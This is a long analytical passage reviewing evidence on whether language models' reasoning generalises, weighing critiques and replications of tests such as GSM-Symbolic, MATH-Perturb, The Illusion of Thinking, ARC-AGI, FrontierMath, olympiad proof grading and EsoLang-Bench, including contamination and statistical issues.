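A model's score on the originals comes from only 100 problems. If it gets 88% of them right, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 100), or about 3 points, so its long-run rate could plausibly be 82%. Phi-3.5-mini's drop from 88.0% to 82.1% could therefore be due to chance. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts.

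They also objected to the emphasis on how much scores varied between sets of 100 new problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it noteworthy that Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. But if a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would typically put about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such sets.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They think a true reasoner who solves a problem once should solve it again whatever the names are, so luck should play almost no part. A model that solved every version of every problem 95% of the time would fail this demanding standard. So would a person who sometimes miscopies a number, though Mirzadeh and colleagues think such slips are very rare on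 problems this easy.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a better method. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it in effect compares each original problem with its own variants. They reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight. At their 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a significant result in about one of the 20, so the effect is probably real for some models. The other 12 may also have changed, since a drop of a few points is hard to detect with so few original problems.

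### Is the altered problem simply harder?

Even a real drop in accuracy may not reflect poor reasoning if the alteration made the problems harder. In the toy template, the program draws a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200, so it cannot produce the original problem, where the total is 62 toys and the answer is 14 balls. Larger numbers give a model more chances to make arithmetic errors, even if it sets up the right additions and subtractions.

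Ivanova and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by measuring how often two models added numbers of various lengths correctly. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right was 86.6% with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the template's larger ones. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was under one point. The estimate covers only one template out of 100, so it shows that number size could matter, but not how much it did.

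Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that modern models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. But this gap grows when a solution needs several calculations. With four, those rates give a 95.7% chance of getting them all right on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new problems. Arithmetic would then explain only about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

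Studies can control for added difficulty in several ways. For GSM1k, people solved both the old and the new problems in a fixed time. Długosz and colleagues instead measured the size of the numbers, which they suspected of making the altered problems harder. They added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, so that 10 counts as 1 and 100 counts as 2, and included this total in their statistical model. Overall, the altered problems contained larger numbers. Once the analysis allowed for that, the change in performance was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models.

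Długosz and colleagues also asked models to write a short program for each problem, which a computer then ran, so that the models didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. Number size no longer had a detectable effect. For Microsoft's small model phi-2, the drop on altered problems also disappeared, which suggests that it had understood the problems but miscalculated. For two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no explanation except that the models were reproducing learned patterns. So Mirzadeh and colleagues may be right about some of their models, but we can't tell which ones from the average drop.

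### The small kiwis

Adding the irrelevant clause produced much larger drops, including over 30 points for GPT-4o, which neither luck nor arithmetic can explain. But people expect a maths problem to mention facts for a reason, so a model might subtract the small kiwis because it interprets the question as excluding them.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this on two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and on the older GPT-4o. Apple hadn't released its GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for the rerun. On all 945 usable problems, scores fell about as much as in Apple's test. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On these, the models scored at most 2 points lower than without the clause, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Apple had also tested GPT-4o, so that model's recovery must come from the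 choice of clauses, not from progress in AI.

The filter may have made the test too easy for the models, though. One rejected clause gave a different price for an item "last month", and another gave a different weight for bags last season. Most people would probably ignore both. If GPT-5.5 tends to label a clause ambiguous when it would mislead a language model, the remaining clauses will be those that models can easily ignore. A second model kept 36% of the same clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, although the drops were negligible with its selection too. The obvious control would be to give people the same problems and count how many make mistakes such as subtracting the kiwis.

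Some of Apple's examples are also hard to call ambiguous. One asks what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Ambiguity probably explains much of the effect, but older models also plainly misread some questions.

### Changes that require a new method

A model that has memorised the method for solving a problem can still succeed when only the numbers change. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore tested two kinds of change in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school-competition problems. The original method still worked on one version but not on the other, which looked almost the same as the original problem.

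In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that those three sit together. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit between the first and the third, next to both. If the three are sitting together, the chance of this is 1/3, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the harder version to the original problem and answered 1/12.

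| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The middle column is a control. Most models' scores fell little there, so they had not simply memorised answers. The exception is MetaMath-13B, whose score on problems from MATH's published training set fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after a small change, while its score on problems from the test set rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The model had evidently learned the training problems themselves. Added difficulty can't easily explain the drop, since the same kind of change didn't lower its score on the test problems.

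The right-hand column is harder to interpret because the annotators often made problems more difficult on purpose, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues say this set is more difficult, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) later made the same point. A student who had never seen the originals would presumably also score lower on the altered set.

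To find out how much of the lost accuracy came from memorised methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying a familiar method, assumption or goal that no longer fitted. Since o1-mini failed 21.5% of the harder problems, memorised methods account for at most about 9 of those percentage points on this estimate. With only 20 solutions per model, these shares are very rough.

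A cleaner test would add a third set of problems, as hard as the altered ones but unlike anything in MATH. If models did better on those than on the altered ones, the resemblance to a familiar problem must have misled them. Huang and colleagues did something similar by showing models the original problem and its solution first. This helped models solve some of the harder problems but made them fail others they had previously solved, so for most models the net gain was under 5 points.

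### Four puzzles of adjustable size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), by another Apple team that included several of the same researchers, used four puzzles instead of altered problems. Each puzzle could be enlarged step by step without changing its rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
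| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into a given order | roughly proportional to n |

A model had to write out every move, and a program checked the list and failed it if any move was illegal. The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They ran each puzzle size 25 times.

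On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead. On large ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time but began to fail at around eight discs.

The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then unexpectedly shrank as accuracy approached zero, even though the models were mostly well below their output limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far such reasoning can scale. It could also mean that training had taught the models to give up or abbreviate when a full answer would be very long.

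### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has about a 4% chance (0.9999³²⁷⁶⁷) of finishing without an error, so it would score close to zero if only error-free solutions counted.

The same arithmetic can produce something like the reported collapse even if a model is equally reliable at every move. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in 18.2% of attempts. A model that got each move right about 99.3% of the time would have the same success rate. It would solve the puzzle 81% of the time with five discs, 43% with seven and 3% with nine, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success.

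Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that random word choice causes the errors. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely word, and it still failed, in some puzzles slightly earlier. This shows that randomness doesn't explain the failures, but accumulating errors still might, because the most likely word can also be wrong.

"The Illusion of Thinking" provides better evidence by reporting where the errors occurred. If a model were equally reliable at every move, its first mistake in Tower of Hanoi should come at about the same point however many discs there are. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten discs and fewer than 50 with twelve. Accumulating errors also can't explain the failures in River Crossing. A model that got 99.3% of moves right would solve the 11-move version 93% of the time, but the models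 mostly failed it, often by about the fourth move.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen credits to Claude Opus. The reply raises three main objections.

The first concerns output limits. Each move takes about 10 tokens, the word fragments that models write, and the models could write at most 64,000. That is enough for 12 discs, which take about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13, which take about 82,000. Models also sometimes cut an answer short to limit its length, as in one output that included the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, well within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs, and the collapse remains.

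The second objection was more damaging. The original study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. It would have counted a model as failing even if the model correctly recognised this. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and point out that models already failed with three. This seems a good answer, because with three pairs there are only 2⁷ = 128 ways to place six people and a boat on two banks, and the rules forbid many of them. Neither the length of the answer nor the size of the search excuses a failure here. In one attempt at the even easier two-pair puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly identified a broken rule.

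Lawsen's third objection is that models could solve the large Tower of Hanoi if they gave the answer in another form. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is plausible because the program needs only a few lines.

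Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model may be able to write one from memory. They compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair for a famous puzzle, and a stronger test would ask for a program that solves a puzzle with newly invented rules. But the point about training data also weakens the original study, because the method for moving the discs by hand is just as famous. If models have already learned that method, the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether they can repeat it hundreds of times without a mistake.

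Perhaps the most striking result in *The Illusion of Thinking* is that models did no better when the prompt included a solution method. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't follow logical steps, but one would equally expect it if the models already knew the method and failed to carry it out. They repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, but the method they supplied was to try every possible move and back up from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to do all the searching.

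The two puzzles therefore support different conclusions. The Tower of Hanoi results show that models from early 2025 were unreliable over hundreds of moves. The River Crossing results show that they were bad at a small planning problem. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this may be because few examples of it appear online. If so, the failure is good evidence against the transfer claim for those models.

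### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

A person can have an ability and fail to show it. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of Stephen Hawking, who lost the power of speech but not the ability to reason. A spoken physics test would have measured the wrong thing. Similarly, a model can fail a test of an ability it has because of an output limit, an ambiguous question, or a long calculation that has little to do with that ability.

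To show that a model lacks an ability, researchers therefore have to remove the other likely causes of failure and find that it still fails. They can let it use a calculator, ask the question in several ways, give it enough room to answer and let it try more than once. Repeated attempts are especially informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the harder round-table problem in 10 of 20 attempts, so a single attempt could have suggested either that it couldn't solve the problem or that it could do so reliably.

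Unreliability still matters, because someone who needs a correct list of 255 moves gets no benefit from knowing that the model understood the puzzle. Whatever its cause, a failure can refute a claim about outcomes, such as the claim that a model dependably solves grade-school problems. Showing that a model doesn't reason at all takes much more evidence, since a model may reason on some problems and rely on familiar patterns for others, as people do.

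Failures also go out of date while people still repeat the conclusions they drew from them. GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024, and by March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost no accuracy when the added clause was clearly irrelevant. According to Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), the company stopped running the unaltered MATH problems on new models because scores had saturated, with Gemini 3 Pro ahead at 96.4% in January. Those scores don't establish how such models would do on the altered problems that need a new method. o1-mini lost 16 points on those, despite scoring 94.3% on the originals. The puzzle results also come from models that companies have since replaced several times, so they can't support a claim about a permanent limit.

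### The rewards for finding failure

Critics can gain from low scores, as developers do from high ones. According to Ivanova and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic received millions of views across social media and the web. They warn that researchers can unintentionally design experiments that favour their own hypothesis. Just as a developer can test 27 versions of a model and publish the best score, a critic can try many alterations and publish the one that lowers scores the most, and nobody outside the team would know how many were tried.

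The choice of headline figure also affects how severe the failure looks. The abstract of *GSM-Symbolic* reports drops of "up to 65%" when an irrelevant clause is added. That was the drop for Phi-3-mini, a small model, while o1-preview lost about 15 points compared with its score on the same kind of problem without the clause.

People who defend the models have their own incentives. In the post that reran the kiwi test, the author describes being frustrated that people were still sharing Apple's results. Lawsen's reply spread a claim about 15-disc puzzles that rested on a handful of trials, and its first version misstated how much models had to write. In both disputes, the critics' revised papers and the attempts to replicate them have been more informative than the first headlines. It also helps when a test's makers release their problems. Apple released the problems with altered names and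 numbers, but not the ones with irrelevant clauses.

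## Do tests with unseen problems give a different picture?

A model may fail an altered version of a familiar problem because the new version is harder. Some test makers avoid comparing the two versions by using new problems that developers can't have trained on. They may keep the problems secret, test models within days of a competition publishing its questions, or choose a subject too obscure for companies to train models for.

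The makers of a private test withhold its items from model developers. If the items stay secret, this rules out contamination. Developers can still train models on the same kind of problem, so a high score could come from that narrow preparation.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The best-known attempt to make preparing for a test useless comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it gets and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, if two people started with the same knowledge and now play chess equally well, the one who needed fewer games is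 more intelligent.

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, a simpler related test. In one puzzle, green outlines lie on a black background, and any area that an outline completely encloses turns yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembered answers shouldn't help.

ARC Prize makes some puzzles public for practice and keeps the rest in a fully private set and a semi-private one. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models because it has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers, and it can't be certain that nobody keeps a copy.

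ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for five years. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough" by OpenAI's o3, which scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. It also disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, but the training makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from practising the format.

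ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. Reasoning models scored below 10% at first but were close to the maximum a year later. ARC Prize found signs of practice here too. It reported in its review of 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had referred to the puzzles' colours by name in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently learned from ARC material that, for example, 3 means green. This is good evidence that it was familiar with the format, but the colour code doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

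### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the grids with games that come without instructions. In one game, tu93, the player must cross a maze with guards and moving patrols. The Decoder reported that when the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, while people had solved all 135 games.

Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only those that at least two of them finished, according to a passage from the foundation that the forum user brianpeiris quoted. A typical person may therefore not be able to solve all the games.

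The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. ARC Prize based this on Chollet's definition of intelligence, on the reasoning that an intelligent player turns what it sees into an effective strategy with little trial and error. By this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 of the two models' replays and reasoning traces. In one common error, a model understood what an action did but formed a false theory of the game from it.

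GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness only six months after the launch. With OpenAI's own features, it took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

A change in the scoring may have helped a little. The foundation first compared models with the second-best person on each level, but now uses the median person who completed it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old standard was so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. The new standard is more lenient towards models that finish levels slowly, but it can't help models that don't finish them.

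Astra's score also depended more on what it could remember than on how long it reasoned. With OpenAI's features, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, where it kept only its own notes, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Some of the earlier models' failures may therefore have come from losing track of a long game, though nobody has shown how many.

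### What the action count leaves out

Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account all the experience a system has had, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken during the test. A model that had practised on 10,000 similar games might master a new one as quickly as a person does and still be a much less efficient learner. People also bring experience, including of video games, but not of thousands of games built to resemble the test.

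ARC Prize has said that it will try to discount gains from targeting the test directly and will focus on systems that weren't specially prepared for the test. It is hard to see how the foundation could enforce this for a commercial model. Anyone can play the public games, players have submitted nearly a million scorecards on them, and a developer could build similar games for reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this for Astra.

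But the records of Astra's play make it unlikely that it relied on habit alone. In one set-up it could write and run its own programs. For tu93 it first wrote a program to solve the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Practice could have taught it this general method, but the method only works if the player discovers each game's rules.

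### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath tests the ability to solve hard mathematics problems, which people already value, and relies on secrecy to keep the test fair. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest can take days. The model submits a short program that returns its final answer, and a computer checks only that answer.

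Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong students and specialists at MIT four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. Epoch reports in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* that OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined.

The dispute over the test's independence began after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while other models had solved less than 2%. The following month, Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" after it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them.

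Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train on the material.

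A verbal promise is weak protection for a test whose results can affect a company's reputation. Epoch was also still finalising the 50 withheld problems when it published its account, so the finished set wasn't available to check the December score.

### Two scores for o3

In April 2025, Epoch tested the publicly released version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it solved only about 10% of the problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* treated the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

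The two scores came from different conditions. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the announcement that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computation on each problem. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Epoch had used a newer edition of the test and probably a different set-up. ARC Prize confirmed that the released o3 was a different, smaller model than the one it had tested in December.

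So the gap is not evidence that o3 had memorised problems. As in the Llama 4 episode, the headline score came from a different model from the one people could use. Keeping a test's problems secret does not prevent this.

### Did access to the problems help?

Epoch can look for an effect of OpenAI's access by comparing OpenAI models' scores on the withheld problems with their scores on the rest. It did this for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The first three tiers then had 290 private problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of 48 problems and their solutions.

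| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The first three tiers have only 53 withheld problems, so the margin of error on the difference there is about 15 points either way, and the results are compatible with either no benefit from access or a considerable one. The Tier 4 results make a large benefit less likely. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern on Tier 4, where five of the eight problems it solved were withheld, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

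A result from one of OpenAI's competitors provides better evidence. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch may not share the problems with other companies without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI has little reason to give a rival that permission. Evidently, a company did not need access to the problems to achieve a very high score.

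Even on unseen problems, some correct answers don't demonstrate the skill that the problem's author meant to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no previous model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the author, that let it skip much of the work. The rules allow models to search the literature, and a mathematician would be glad to find such a paper. But the model's success is evidence of research skill more than of the ability to carry out the long derivation that the author had in mind.

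### Errors that secrecy hid

Few outsiders can check a private test. Epoch first estimated that 7% of the FrontierMath problems contained errors. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, 19 months after the benchmark's launch, addressed errors in 42% of them.

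In the first three tiers, Epoch corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed another five. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% would then have been 87% of that maximum, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected test. This calculation is rough because models may have been able to pass some faulty problems, but it suggests that much of the apparent jump between March and June came from the corrections. Epoch, however, presented the new scores as showing a significant increase in ability.

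The errors also made forecasts too pessimistic. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70%, after allowing for errors in a tenth of the problems. The models may already have been close to the highest score possible with the faulty problems included.

The long-term rise is too large for corrections to explain. Leading models scored 2% before o3 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, yet he had predicted only 32% by the end of that year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 alone.

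### Olympiad problems, a few hours old

Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year, so testers who act quickly can use them before they enter training data. *MathArena* (2025), a project from ETH Zurich, uses a program to collect the problems, run the models and check their final answers. It covered over 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. Its results suggested that AIME 2024 problems had leaked into training data, but the best models also did well on competitions held after those models were released. For these models, contamination had raised some scores but was not the main reason they did well.

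Models that scored well when only the final number counted could hardly write a valid proof. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave models the six problems of the US mathematical olympiad within hours of their release in March 2025 and had human experts mark the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and the others less than 5%. At the time, these results were some of the best evidence that high scores on final answers overstated how well models reasoned.

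That picture changed about four months later, in July 2025, when Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Epoch AI (2025) thought this was less surprising than it looked, because Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad in May, and the problems it solved in July were no harder. Epoch's point also suggests that the near-zero scores in March may have understated how close the earlier models were to success.

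Google said it had prepared Deep Think for the event by giving it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on approaching olympiad questions. Human contestants prepare in much the same way, but it means that Deep Think succeeded at a kind of problem it had been prepared for.

A year after models produced poor proofs, MathArena tested models on the 2026 US olympiad. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, or 40 of 42 points, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports that GPT-5.4's one serious failure was on the fifth problem, where it gave an invalid counterexample to a true statement.

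Three language models marked these solutions, whereas people marked the 2025 ones. Model judges sometimes accept false claims, as Ren and colleagues' experts found, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. But these three would have to be extremely lenient to account for a rise from 25% to 95%, and they gave Opus less than half the points.

By the summer, even cheap models could solve new olympiad problems. The software company Cline ran eight models on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and had the proofs graded blind. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, scored 30 points, one more than gold required, for 12 cents. Leading models had already produced perfect runs. Cline sells a tool for running models and benefits from a striking headline, and the one-point margin could be luck. Still, a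 score of 30 requires several essentially complete proofs of new problems.

In March 2025, it was fair to object that models could produce numerical answers to competition mathematics problems but not proofs. A year later, they could produce both. Judging whether they can do equally well in a less practised field requires other evidence.

### Programming languages that nobody uses

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, looked for a field that companies had no reason to train their models on. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or curiosities. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands and none that adds two numbers, so a program has to subtract one from the first number and add one to the second until the first reaches zero.

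Public code in these languages is rare. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 projects labelled as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, compared with 684,596 as Python. They argue that no company would pay to train a model to use languages without commercial value.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when it could see its program's errors and revise the program up to five times. No model solved anything beyond the 20 easiest problems when given only the instructions, or the instructions and three solved examples. Adding the examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average.

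The problems were the same, so the models hadn't lost the ability to think of a method. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity, but also say the languages are hard by design. A good human programmer with a manual would find Brainfuck slow and error-prone too. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, models should do best in the languages with the most public code.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
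|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The scores don't follow that order. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer projects than Brainfuck, and solved nothing in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Five languages with so few successes are too little evidence to refute the explanation, but some of the failures probably come from the languages themselves.

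Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Wang and colleagues that used easier languages derived from Python. In one of these languages, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Testing both models and programmers on a new language no harder than Python would separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty much better.

The test itself may also give companies a reason to train for it, which would undermine the argument that nobody will. Companies that want a good score can train for it with RLVR, since the language's interpreter can check each program. A later rise in scores on EsoLang-Bench would therefore be weaker evidence of transfer than a high score before anyone knew of the test. GPT-5.4 and the other models in the study are no longer the strongest, so their low scores show what models could do in early 2026, not the current limit.

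### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Critics often point out that a model can win an olympiad medal and still fail a question that a child could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents a test of 544 such questions, written by Google researchers, who kept 432 of them private. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

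The researchers chose questions that were easy for people and hard for models. At least one of five models had failed each seed question in at least one of four attempts, and at least three of four people then had to solve it without tools. They wrote three variants of each seed question with the same logic, which gave 136 families of four questions.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues' main measure is much stricter. It estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 right answers in all. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

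| Model | One attempt | Same question, four times | Whole family, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The researchers describe the result as a lack of reliability, which fits some models better than others. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between attempts, almost always failing the same 11 or so questions and getting the rest right. Spread over different families, 11 failures are enough to fail 8% of them, which is nearly the whole gap between 92.4% and 100%. GPT-6 Luna was unreliable in the ordinary sense, since it often got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another.

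On the seed questions in the final test, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models did better. The researchers didn't measure people on whole families, but if a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each question, they would get all four in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. So these results don't show that the best models are less dependable than people, although the models make different mistakes.

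Most of the mistakes also have little to do with reasoning. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning helped much less with these mistakes. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its strict score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

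One kind of error does support the critics. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. MATH-Perturb found the same kind of error in older models. Newer models still make it, but it accounts for a small share of their few wrong answers.

### Transfer, or a new target?

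Most of these tests became easy for models soon after they appeared.

| Test | Early result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | near 0%, 2020 | 87.5%, December 2024 | nearly five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | single digits, March 2025 | nearly saturated, March 2026 | one year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1%, March 2026 | 62.7% (standard harness), September 2026 | six months |
| FrontierMath | 2%, late 2024 | 94% (corrected version), September 2026 | under two years |
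| US olympiad proofs | about 25%, spring 2025 | 95%, spring 2026 | one year |

A critic can read the first three rows as evidence that developers optimised for each version of ARC-AGI in turn. Models did well on each version after developers had time to study it, then did badly on the next. If success on one version had shown a general ability to learn new tasks, models should have done better on the next. A model's first score on a new format, before anyone can prepare for it, is therefore better evidence of transfer than a record set months later.

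But first scores on a new edition would be low even if earlier gains had been completely general. A new edition is only worth publishing if current models find it hard, so its makers will tend to choose tasks on which models fail. ARC-AGI-3 also demanded long sequences of actions, which the grid puzzles in earlier editions didn't.

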